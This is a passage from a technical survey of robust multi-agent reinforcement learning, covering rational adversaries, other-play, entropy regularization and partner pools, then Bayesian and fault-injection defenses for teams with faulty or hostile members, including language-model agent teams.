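Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, found a weakness of this kind in Overcooked. Two cooks that trained together in a cramped kitchen learned to walk clockwise around each other and scored 240. One of these cooks scored 4.6 with a partner that walked counterclockwise, because each waited for the other to move out of the way.

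### An adversary that ruins the task

Adversarial training pairs an agent trying to maximize its reward, called the victim, with an adversary whose only aim is to minimize that reward. Lauffer and colleagues use a small shared-reward game to show what goes wrong. The game's payoffs appear in an earlier draft of their paper.

| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
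| **Victim plays A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Victim plays B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The adversary always plays E, so the victim gets −1 whatever it does and cannot learn to do better. This is self-sabotage because the adversary also gets −1, and it could have earned more against any victim by playing C or D.

### Requiring the adversary to be rational

The remedy is to allow only adversaries that some partner could have made sensible. If $O_i$ is the adversarial objective, agent $i$ solves

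$$\max_{\pi_i} \; O_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i}) \ \text{for some } \pi'_{-i},$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i})$ is the set of best responses to the policies $\pi'_{-i}$. The partner that justifies the adversary's behavior can be imaginary. Lauffer and colleagues call this rationality-preserving policy optimization.

In the example, C is a best response to a victim that plays A, and D is a best response to one that plays B, but E is never a best response. If the victim plays A with probability $x$, the adversary can now reduce the victim's reward only to the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. The victim does best with $x = 0.5$, which guarantees it 0.5.

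This guarantee gives up some reward, since a pair that always plays A and C earns 1. A victim that always plays A would also average 0.5 if half its partners played C and half played D, so mixing only makes the result independent of the partner. In a longer game, the victim can do better by watching its partner and adapting.

Requiring adversaries to be rational rules out sabotage, but training with them can still make an agent too pessimistic. In the stag hunt with pooled rewards, playing safe is a best response to a partner that plays safe, so a rational adversary may do it. The most the victim can guarantee itself is an average of 1.55, by hunting 35% of the time. Two agents that agreed to play safe would get 4, and two that hunted would get 10. Rational adversaries should therefore be only some of an agent's training partners.

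### Manipulators and the look-ahead gradient

Checking whether a policy is a best response to any possible partner is impractical in a large game. Rational policy gradient, the training algorithm, instead gives the adversary a partner of its own, called a manipulator. The adversary plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and learns only to maximize its own reward there. The manipulator takes over the goal of harming the victim, which it can pursue only by changing what the adversary learns. Each update has four steps:

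1. A copy of the adversary plays with the manipulator and takes one or more learning steps toward a higher reward.
2. The updated copy plays with the victim.
3. The manipulator changes its policy in the direction that would have made the updated copy worse for the victim.
4. The real adversary takes an ordinary learning step with the manipulator.

The third step uses a look-ahead gradient, which measures how the manipulator's behavior affects the victim through the adversary's learning. Suppose that the manipulator plays A with probability $m$ and the adversary plays C with probability $y$ and otherwise D. After a learning step of size $\alpha$, the adversary plays C with probability $y' = y + \alpha(2m-1)$. The victim's reward is $xy' + (1-x)(1-y')$, so its derivative with respect to $m$ is

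$$2\alpha\,(2x - 1).$$

If the victim plays A 90% of the time, the derivative is $1.6\alpha$. The manipulator therefore lowers $m$ and plays B more often, which leads the adversary to learn D, the action this victim handles worst. No choice of $m$ can lead the adversary to learn E. After training, the designer discards the manipulator.

The adversary trains with the manipulator but has to play with the victim, so it may behave badly in situations it has never encountered. A manipulator could exploit this by keeping those situations out of the adversary's training. Partner-play regularization prevents this by having the adversary play a small share of its training games with the victim, still for its own reward. Lauffer and colleagues found that a weight of 0.1 to 0.2 on these games made agents most robust, and that too large a weight leaves the manipulator with no influence.

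There is no proof that the adversary ends up playing a true best response. Sample estimates of the look-ahead gradient are also noisy, so training needs large batches.

### Attacks that reveal a weakness

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in a game where two agents gather red and green coins and then meet. Each receives a reward of 1 if the coins drawn from their two collections match in color. In this version, neither agent could see the other's position. The researchers trained victims in several ways, froze them, and attacked each one with new adversaries.

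The last column shows a regret-based attack, in which the adversary looks for behavior that another agent handles well but the victim does not.

| How the victim trained | Score in training | Unrestricted attack | Rational attack | Rational regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Unrestricted adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rational adversary | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
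| Rational regret adversary | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted attack reduced every score to zero by collecting no coins, so it could not distinguish a good victim from a bad one. The regret attack exposed a weakness in the self-play agent that the ordinary rational attack missed, so surviving one rational attack is weak evidence of robustness. Training against a regret adversary gave the best combination of training score and resistance to attack.

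Rational attacks are also unreliable in Overcooked. In the cramped kitchen, an unrestricted adversary stood in front of the plate dispenser, which stops any partner from serving soup. The rational adversary discovered the counterclockwise walk, but it found a weakness in only two of five runs, according to the earlier draft.

### Adversarial diversity

Another approach trains several teams at once and rewards each for being incompatible with the others, in the hope of covering every sensible way to play. With $m$ policies, adversarial diversity maximizes

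$$\sum_i \Big( U(\pi_i, \pi_i) - \frac{\lambda}{m-1} \sum_{j \ne i} U(\pi_i, \pi_j) \Big),$$

where $U(\pi_i, \pi_j)$ is the score when policy $i$ plays with policy $j$. The first term is the self-play score and the second penalizes good cross-play.

Agents can satisfy this objective by sabotaging strangers. In another game from the paper, the first player chooses A or B and the second chooses C, D, E or F.

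| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The two sensible teams are A with C and B with F. They score 1 each in self-play and 0 in cross-play, for a total of 2. If the teams switch to A with D and B with E, they score only 0.9 each, but their cross-play score falls to −1. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the total rises to 2.3. Yet whatever the first player does, D is worse than C and E is worse than F.

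An existing remedy, CoMeDi, tries to stop agents from telling self-play from cross-play. It cannot work here because the agents observe nothing before they act. Lauffer and colleagues instead added manipulators to adversarial diversity, which rules out D and E. In the cramped kitchen, the three methods scored as follows.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
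| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with manipulators | 240 | 240 |

The first two methods had low cross-play scores because their agents blocked the plate dispenser, so the scores are not evidence of different strategies. Rational teams turned out to be compatible because the cramped kitchen leaves little room for truly different strategies.

In two more complicated kitchens, self-play agents did very poorly with partners from other runs, even with a higher entropy bonus, while agents trained with manipulators scored much higher. The advantage was smaller in reduced versions of Hanabi, where the higher entropy bonus alone made separate self-play runs far more compatible. Diversity with manipulators did not protect agents in the coin game, where the regret attack cut their score from 0.98 to 0.25.

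Adversarial diversity took about twice as long to train as self-play, and adding manipulators roughly tripled that time, to about six times as long as self-play. But the overhead grows only linearly with the number of learning agents.

### Populations of varied partners

Fictitious co-play uses no adversarial partners. It trains a new agent to maximize its average score with a pool of frozen partners, which are copies of several self-play teams saved early, midway and late in training. The fully trained partners are approximately best responses to the partners they trained with, so they have no incentive to sabotage, and the early copies are merely unskilled.

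The best recent evidence for partner populations comes from Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained both the partner pool and the new agent on thousands of randomly generated kitchens, and had the new agent predict the next state, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In games with 73 people on two standard layouts, the agent scored higher than all five rival methods, even though four of them had trained on those layouts and it had not.

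Varying the partners and varying the environment solve different problems. Agents trained with ordinary partner pools did much worse in new environments, and every method trained on a single layout failed on 100 unfamiliar kitchens. In a simpler task, where two agents must meet at one of two goals, an agent trained by self-play on many layouts scored about half as much as the combined method when both the partner and the goals were new.

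A pool cannot prepare an agent for habits that none of its members have, as in the free-riding experiment by Qu and colleagues.

### Other-play

Other-play changes the labels rather than the partners. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of renaming states and actions that leave the game unchanged. In each training episode, one agent plays with a partner whose labels have been shuffled by a random symmetry $\phi$:

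$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big].$$

Hu, Lerer and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, and score about 0.11 on average with a partner from another training run. Other-play shuffles the nine equal levers during training, so agents can't coordinate on a particular one. They learn to choose the tenth instead and score 0.9. Training with a pool of self-play partners would not help, because none of them would choose the tenth lever.

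In Hanabi, where the card colors are interchangeable, other-play raised the cross-play score of SAD agents from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25. The score reached 22.07 when the agents were also trained to predict whether a card is playable. Twenty people from a board game club averaged 15.75 when playing with the best of these agents and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Other-play is not very sensitive to how it is implemented. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* compared 11 implementations in Yokai, a newer cooperative card game. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones.

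However, other-play must be given the symmetries, and some arbitrary conventions still work after the shuffling. One Hanabi agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works equally well when the colors are swapped. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) learned 11 approximate symmetries for Hanabi instead of specifying them by hand. Agents trained with these symmetries averaged 23.59 when their partners' policies were transformed by them, but the procedure may not find every symmetry.

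### High-entropy training

A large entropy bonus removes arbitrary conventions without requiring a list of the symmetries. If both agents must act fairly randomly, neither can rely on a private signal from the other, so the signal never becomes established. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that every shared-reward game has a finite threshold for the bonus. Above that threshold, idealized learning reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats interchangeable options alike. The proof assumes infinitely small learning steps and a separate table entry for every history and action. After training, each agent always takes its most probable action, which recovers much of the reward lost to randomness.

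In two-player Hanabi, increasing the entropy weight from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score barely changed. With four players, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10. A two-player run took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for off-belief learning, the specialized method that had held the record.

The threshold can be so high that the agents learn no useful cooperation. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can send an arbitrary signal with no penalty, reveal the animal for a penalty, or end the game for a reward of 1. If Bob always guesses, revealing with a penalty of 3 is worthwhile when he is right more than 70% of the time. With a penalty of 8, he must be right more than 95% of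 the time. High-entropy training found the best convention-free policy in the first case. In the second, Bob was too random during training, so Alice learned to end the game.

Yokai has the same problem, because self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the agents had almost stopped learning. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination (2026)* reports that in a card game, the two scores differed even at an entropy weight of 100,000.

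Agents that work well together may still be poor partners for people. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that high-entropy Hanabi agents scored 24.43 with each other but 11.64 with bots trained on human games.

### Partners written as code

Chirra and colleagues also tested a newer approach, in which a language model writes the policy as a program. The model is told to make the program work with independently written partners, and has two hours to run it against itself and revise it. The table averages the scores over six layouts of Overcooked V2, a version designed to require more coordination.

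| Method | Partner from the same run | Partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Some of the model's notes show that it built its own varied pool by writing alternative partners to test its program against. Shared knowledge from pretraining may help separate runs agree, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because programs written by different companies' models also worked together and did well on two new layouts.

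Programs did worse than trained networks in Hanabi, where players must remember a long history. Combining the two worked best. Networks trained by self-play, with a bonus for matching a program based on written human conventions, scored 24.14 with each other and 21.75 with the bots trained on human games.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The rationality requirement behaves very differently when agents have different rewards. Consider a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

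| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so every rational adversary defects. An unrestricted adversary would also defect, because that minimizes the victim's reward. Requiring the adversary to be rational therefore changes nothing, and the victim learns to defect as well.

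Pooling the rewards reverses this. Each agent then receives 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Cooperation is now the only best response, so the requirement excludes defection as sabotage. How the designer divides the rewards can therefore determine whether defection is the only rational action or sabotage.

More partners are rational when the game is repeated. A tit-for-tat partner cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that defects once against it gains 2 immediately but loses 3 in the next round, so cooperation is a best response if the discount factor is at least 2/3. Constant defection is still a best response to a partner that always defects. The table gives total discounted rewards for a discount factor of 0.9.

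| Agent's policy | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Best possible | 10 | 30 | 50 |

All three partners are rational, since each is a best response to someone. But an adversary that minimizes the victim's reward still selects the partner that always defects. Training against it teaches the victim to defect too. Compared with tit-for-tat, defecting gets the victim 1 more with that partner but 16 less with a reciprocating one. A richer set of partners doesn't help if the adversary always selects the same one.

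A regret adversary would instead play tit-for-tat against a victim that always defects, because the victim has a regret of 16 against tit-for-tat and none against another defector. This works only if the set of partners excludes those that always cooperate. A victim that plays tit-for-tat has a regret of 20 against them, so the adversary would teach it to exploit any partner that lets it.

The manipulators must also remember earlier moves so that they can reciprocate, or the adversary has no reason to cooperate with them. Lauffer and colleagues define policies that depend only on the current observation, but note that agents with memory would work too. They used manipulators with adversarial diversity only in cooperative games.

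Their mixed-motive tests show another danger. In the game of chicken, if one agent yields and the other refuses, the one that refuses earns 1 and the one that yields loses 1. If neither yields, both lose 10. Refusing is a best response to a partner that yields, so the rational adversary always refused and the victim learned to yield. This protects the victim from losing 10, but any partner that refuses to yield can exploit it.

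*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies (2026)* handles these conflicts by grouping partners by purpose. The agent earns its main reward with varied cooperative partners. The algorithm uses aggressive partners, such as constant defectors, to measure how easily others can exploit the agent, and another group of cooperators to measure how greedy it is. It then subtracts penalties for exploitability and greed. Placing the same partner in more than one group gives the agent contradictory feedback about the same action.

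### Choosing partners in each setting

For a shared-reward team, the designer should start with competent partners from separate runs, add less skilled copies of them, and vary the environment as well. Higher entropy is easy to try first, and other-play is worth adding when the symmetries are known. A rational regret adversary can then search for weaknesses that the partner pool did not expose. Training should still include ordinary self-play, so that the team doesn't give up good joint plans to protect itself from unlikely partners. Team members that are actually hostile need separate defenses, because they may not act rationally.

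In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent won't learn to cooperate whichever rational partners it trains with. The designer has to change the rewards or have the same agents play each other repeatedly.

For repeated mixed-motive games, the pool should contain some constant defectors and reciprocating partners that differ in how quickly they punish and forgive. Partners that always cooperate should be used in a separate test for greed. Populations are easier to adapt to this setting than the other methods because the designer can choose their members directly. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used varied pools in both shared-reward and mixed-motive tasks and outperformed earlier methods. However, their agents also had a memory of other agents' behavior and a network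 that adjusted the policy to it.

Other-play and high entropy can still remove arbitrary conventions when agents' interests conflict, but neither gives an agent a reason to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma has no interchangeable actions for other-play to shuffle. Randomness can also make a reciprocating partner punish by accident, so reciprocity needs to be more forgiving.

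## Protecting a shared-reward team from faulty or hostile members

Training with rational partners prepares a team for teammates with unfamiliar habits, but not for a robot with a jammed motor or one that an attacker controls. Such a robot may act in ways that no reward would justify. The rest of the team therefore has to withstand self-sabotage, the same behavior that ruins ordinary adversarial training.

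One compromised member turns a shared-reward problem into a game between a team and an opponent whose identity is hidden. Engineers call a failure Byzantine if the affected member can do anything and the others don't know which member it is. The team also loses the benefit of sharing a secret list of random numbers, because the compromised member has the list too.

In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) test their method on a two-agent game that shows the trade-off between cooperating with a healthy teammate and guarding against a compromised one. The game lasts 100 rounds. In one state the agents succeed by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different actions. Suppose each success earns 1. Two healthy agents that share a convention for choosing actions earn 100. A compromised agent that knows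 the convention can break it every time, so a partner that follows it earns nothing. The partner can guarantee an average of 50 by choosing at random, but with a healthy teammate this gives up half the reward.

If the other agent is compromised with probability $b$, following the convention earns $1-b$ per round and choosing at random earns 1/2, so the agent should follow the convention only while $b$ is below 1/2. It does better still by learning from outcomes. Over 100 rounds with $b = 1/3$, following the convention until the first failure and then randomizing averages 83 points, provided that healthy agents never make mistakes, compared with 67 for always following it and 50 for always randomizing. The adversary gains nothing by waiting, because each round it behaves well earns the pair a full point.

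The best defense depends on whether the failure is random, worst-case or caused by an adversary with its own goal. A random failure, such as a gripper that opens at odd moments, often happens when it can do little harm, whereas a worst-case failure happens when it does the most harm. If an adversary only wants a warehouse robot to take certain parcels to the wrong dock, the team may be able to prevent this by giving those parcels to other robots.

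### Hidden types and beliefs

Li and colleagues give every agent a hidden type, which is 0 if the agent is healthy and 1 if it is compromised. Nature draws the types at the start of an episode, and they stay the same until it ends. At most one agent is compromised, and an adversary's actions replace its own. Each healthy agent uses its history $H$ of observations and actions to form a belief $p(\theta \mid H)$ about the list of types $\theta$, and its policy depends on this belief. The team solves

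$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)} \Big[ \min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(\pi, \hat\pi) \Big],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy and $V_\theta$ is the team's expected return when the types are $\theta$. Earlier methods used the prior $p(\theta)$ throughout, so their agents treated a proven teammate and a suspicious one alike.

The paper proves that, with unlimited evidence, which lets the agents identify the true types, the belief-based policy does at least as well against the worst adversary as one based on the prior. The theorem does not cover the early part of an episode, when a wrong guess about types may lose the game.

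Bayes' rule requires a model of how teammates behave, which the agents don't have at deployment. The algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, therefore trains a neural network to predict the types from each agent's history. The designer knows the true types during training and can correct the network's predictions. The adversary learns faster than the team, so the team always trains against an attack close to the strongest one possible against its current policy.

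To test the result, Li and colleagues froze each team and trained a new adversary to control each member in turn. They compared EIR-MAPPO with MAPPO (a standard method for training teams), several robust methods, and a version of EIR-MAPPO without beliefs. Averaged over a broad range of attacks, EIR-MAPPO beat these baselines by 5.81% in the two-agent game, 5.88% in a foraging task and 25.45% in StarCraft. Against worst-case adversaries, it did about as well as agents that were told the true types.

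In one StarCraft battle, the compromised agent advanced as if to shield two damaged teammates. Agents without beliefs retreated behind it and left another teammate exposed, while agents with beliefs kept protecting one another and concentrating their fire.

### Updating a belief after a missed action

In training, half of the episodes have no adversary, and in the other half one agent, chosen uniformly at random, is compromised. With four agents, each is compromised with probability 1/8. A healthy agent can rule itself out, so it should assign each teammate a 1/7 probability of being compromised.

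Suppose the team is attacking one enemy and a teammate fails to fire. Healthy teammates miss an expected shot 5% of the time, and compromised ones 60% of the time. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{compromised} \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{\frac{1}{7} \times 0.60}{\frac{1}{7} \times 0.60 + \frac{6}{7} \times 0.05} \approx 0.67.$$

A second miss raises the probability to 96%. If the teammate fires as expected instead, it falls to 46%.

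As the table shows, these numbers depend heavily on two assumptions that may not hold. Real faults may be much rarer than faults in training, and a healthy teammate may have unusual habits, perhaps because it trained elsewhere.

| Misses in a row | Faults in 50% of episodes | Faults in 1% of episodes | Faults in 50% of episodes, healthy teammate misses 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.3% | 14% |
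| 1 | 67% | 2.9% | 20% |
| 2 | 96% | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 81% | 36% |

An agent trained with frequent faults will overestimate the probability that a teammate is faulty when faults are rare. If it stops cooperating once its estimate passes 50%, it will stop after a teammate misses once, although at a fault rate of 1% it should wait for three misses.

More evidence does not correct a wrong idea of normal behavior. If the agent expects healthy teammates to miss 5% of the time, it will eventually become almost certain that any teammate missing more than about 26% of the time is compromised, even if that teammate is healthy. Training for the belief network needs to include healthy but unfamiliar partners, or the network will learn to treat another team's conventions as an attack.

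### Adversaries with their own goals

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, replace the two types with a continuum. An agent's type is now its private reward function, which can range from the team's reward to its exact opposite. No team can train against infinitely many goals, so their method, BATPAL, groups adversaries by how much damage they do to a fixed reference team. An adversary that lowers the reference team's return to $V$ has severity

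$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max} - V}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the return without an adversary and $V_{\min}$ is the return under the worst one. In one StarCraft battle, $V_{\max}$ is 15.3 and $V_{\min}$ is 4. An adversary that lowers the return to 12 has a severity of 0.29. With four equal bands, it belongs to the band from 0.25 to 0.5.

BATPAL trains one adversary for each band of attack severity, using two copies of the game. In one copy, the adversary plays with the reference team to check whether its severity is still within the band. In the other, it plays with the team being trained and tries to do as much harm as it can. The team trains against adversaries from all the bands, and a belief network estimates which agent is compromised and how severe the attack is.

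This gives the team varied opponents, because adversaries that do very different amounts of damage must behave differently. It also stops the team from preparing only for the most destructive attack. Kazari and Dán prove that a policy trained for the mildest of four bands falls short of the best response to the actual attack by at most a quarter of the range from $V_{\min}$ to $V_{\max}$. But the proof assumes that agents see the full state, and it covers a policy trained for one known band. BATPAL instead produces a single policy that must infer the band.

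The table compares BATPAL with other methods under two attacks that none of them had trained against. One minimizes the team's reward, while the other is also meant to look normal. The last column shows results for a team that trained against the specific attack and was told about it. StarCraft scores are win rates, and foraging scores are rescaled rewards.

| Test | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | MAPPO | Attack known |
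|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, no attack | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| StarCraft, most harmful | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| StarCraft, harder to detect | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Foraging, no attack | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Foraging, most harmful | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Foraging, harder to detect | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

BATPAL was not always the best method. In a larger StarCraft battle, it won 29% of games against the adversary from EIR-MAPPO's training, while EIR-MAPPO won 51%.

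Beliefs account for much of BATPAL's advantage. Without them, its StarCraft win rate under the most harmful attack fell from 0.72 to 0.33. Surprisingly, replacing the belief with the true severity and victim lowered the win rate to 0.34. Kazari and Dán explain that severity does not identify the method of attack. The team may also have relied too much on perfect labels because it always trained with them.

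Defending against several compromised agents is much harder than defending against one. A team of ten contains 120 possible groups of three, and BATPAL has to train the team to handle all of them. After such training, the team won 32% of games under the most harmful attack when two agents were compromised. When three were compromised, teams trained with BATPAL or either of the two rival methods won no games.

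### Faults that move between agents

A fixed type poorly describes an intermittent fault, such as a loose cable that fails for a moment and then works again. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, train teams to handle such faults with a method called MARTA. At each training step, a program called the Switcher decides whether an agent should fail and which one. If one should, a separate adversary picks that agent's actions, either at random or to do the most harm.

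The Switcher tries to lower the team's reward but incurs a penalty $c$ for each fault, so it causes one only when the expected damage exceeds $c$. Suppose a stalled car reduces the team's reward by 1 on an open road and by 8 at a junction. The Switcher stalls cars only at junctions if $c = 3$, but if $c = 0$ it stalls them everywhere, which tends to make the team too cautious. In the paper's traffic task, the trained Switcher concentrated faults at junctions and where cars enter or leave.

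A designer who can't choose a sensible penalty can instead give the Switcher a budget of at most $n$ faults. The Switcher observes how many remain. When only one is left, it should save that fault for the junction rather than use it on the open road.

Mguni and colleagues proved that the method converges when agents represent their values with tables or linear functions, but their proof does not cover neural networks. They tested the method by adding it to QMIX and VDN, the value-factorization methods described earlier. The table gives returns with faults, averaged over three training runs.

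| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Catching a runner | 395 | 480 | 347 | 420 |
| StarCraft, three agents | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |

The QMIX and VDN columns are not comparable because their tests used different fault settings. MARTA's largest percentage gain, 116.7% for VDN in StarCraft, is among the least certain because the standard deviation of the ordinary VDN score, 3.14, was larger than the score itself.

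MARTA and EIR-MAPPO performed similarly when one fixed agent was prone to faults in both training and testing, but MARTA did better when any agent could fail at any step. This makes sense because EIR-MAPPO relies on beliefs about which teammate is faulty, and knowing which one just failed is of little use if a different one fails next. Designers should therefore start with a belief-based method like EIR-MAPPO if they expect a lasting fault or a hijacked agent, and with MARTA if they expect brief malfunctions.

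### What protection costs

Protecting a team can lower its performance when no member is faulty or hostile. In Kazari and Dán's foraging test, EIR-MAPPO scored 0.59 without an attack, compared with 0.97 for MAPPO. These scores are rescaled in a way that exaggerates the difference, but the original rewards, about 0.60 and 0.73, still show a loss of 18%. EIR-MAPPO also did worse than MAPPO under five of the ten attacks in that task. In StarCraft, it lost almost no performance when there was no attack. Li and colleagues found no loss in their own tests, which used a different foraging map.

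Whether a lower score without attacks is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. Generalized Maxmin, another robust method in the comparison, scored 0.18 lower than MAPPO in foraging without an attack but 0.20 higher under the attack designed to look normal. It is therefore worth using only if such attacks occur in more than $0.18/(0.18+0.20)$, or 47%, of episodes. BATPAL lost nothing in this task, so it is worth using even if attacks are rare.

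Robust training also takes longer. BATPAL took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long to train as ordinary MAPPO, and EIR-MAPPO took 2.1 to 3.5 times as long. In the traffic task, QMIX with MARTA learned more slowly than ordinary QMIX at first but later overtook it.

### Teams of language models

Suspicion can also make teams of language models less effective. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to agree on one of the whole numbers that members had initially proposed, with no agent preferring any particular number. With Qwen3-14B and no hostile members, the groups succeeded in 75.4% of runs. When the instructions warned that hostile members might be present, success fell to 59.1%. Actual hostile members did harm mainly by preventing agreement, and rarely led the group to a bad number.

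In classical theory, a fully connected group of $N$ members, $B$ of them Byzantine, is guaranteed to reach agreement only if $N \ge 3B + 1$. Fifteen honest members can therefore tolerate up to seven hostile ones if they follow a suitable procedure. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that small Llama models did not discover such a procedure on their own. With two hostile members, 15 honest members agreed in only one of ten trials. They agreed in all ten when a filter removed the two highest and two lowest proposals before each member made its next one.

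The filter does not need an exact count of hostile members. When nobody was hostile, removing six proposals from each end discarded most of the honest proposals but still raised agreement from 60% to 100%. But the hostile agents in these experiments pushed toward extreme numbers and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer adversary could keep its proposals within the honest range.

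Answers to questions can't be sorted from low to high, so a team needs another way to find the bad ones. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores the answers it receives. It discards the lowest-scoring ones, up to a fixed number, if they score below its own answer, then revises its answer using the rest. An earlier method relied on each agent's self-reported confidence, which a hostile agent can exaggerate.

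Each team had four strong models, two weaker ones that made honest mistakes, and one hostile model that always claimed full confidence. On commonsense questions, relying on reported confidence cut average accuracy from 69.0% to 14.3%. When the agents did their own scoring, accuracy stayed at 69.5%. There were only 30 questions, but the difference is very large. Scoring protected the honest agents but did not make the team more accurate than it was before the discussion. With seven agents and three rounds, it also takes 49 model calls, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

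The best team structure depends on the fault. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) introduced mistakes into agents' work and found that hierarchical teams lost 5.5% of their performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. Letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector helped teams recover from up to 96.4% of the errors. However, a supervisor that can correct a bad message may have no way to replace a missing one. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) found that when messages disappeared at a late stage of administrative tasks, flat teams still succeeded at least 94.4% of the time, while hierarchical and sequential teams always failed.

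Extra agents are useful when one can replace another, but they add ways to fail when everyone must agree. *ResMAS* (2026) finds that teams with more agents and more links between them withstand random failures better. Berdoz and colleagues found that even without hostile members, the rate of successful agreement fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

### When the unusual partner is selfish

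In the costly backup game, a partner that always rests may be broken, hostile or selfish, and the agent can't tell which while it keeps working. If the agent stops, a selfish partner has a reason to start working, because otherwise neither earns anything. A broken or hostile partner will keep resting despite this incentive.

Suppose that when the agent rests, a selfish partner works in 90% of rounds and a broken one in 10%. If both types are equally likely at first, seeing the partner work once raises the probability that it is selfish to 90%. Resting as a test lowers the agent's average reward from a guaranteed 0.6 to 0.5.

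Hidden types and Bayesian beliefs carry over to mixed-motive games, and Kazari and Dán's types are already private reward functions. The designer has to add selfish partners to the list of types and make the agent predict each type's behavior from its own recent actions, since a selfish partner reacts to them. Severity bands carry over less well because they can put a selfish partner and a broken one in the same band. The agent then prepares for the most harmful member of that band instead of giving the selfish partner a reason to cooperate.

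Excluding a suspect is also riskier in mixed-motive settings, because a selfish partner that is wrongly excluded loses its incentive to cooperate and may retaliate. In a shared-reward team, a healthy agent that the others wrongly ignore still has an incentive to help the team. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, suppose a tit-for-tat partner defects once by accident. An agent that treats this as a permanent fault and defects from then on earns less than half of what it would by continuing to cooperate. Li and colleagues, Kazari and Dán, and Mguni and colleagues tested only shared-reward teams, so their results do not measure this risk.

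Filters that discard extreme proposals have a similar problem, because in a mixed-motive group an extreme proposal may be honest. If five firms want deliveries at 9, 9, 10, 10 and 17 o'clock, dropping the earliest and latest proposals discards the request of the firm that needs the late delivery, and that firm may then leave the arrangement. The filter is safer for questions of fact, where the firms can check the answer independently.

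MARTA's practice faults can still prepare agents for real breakdowns when each agent learns from its own reward, but a selfish agent can exploit a partner that excuses every apparent breakdown. In the backup game, an agent that pretends to be broken avoids the penalty for working whenever its partner does the job instead. The partner therefore needs evidence that is hard to fake, such as a reading from the motor itself, before it excuses a missed turn.

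## Keeping self-interested agents cooperating under noise

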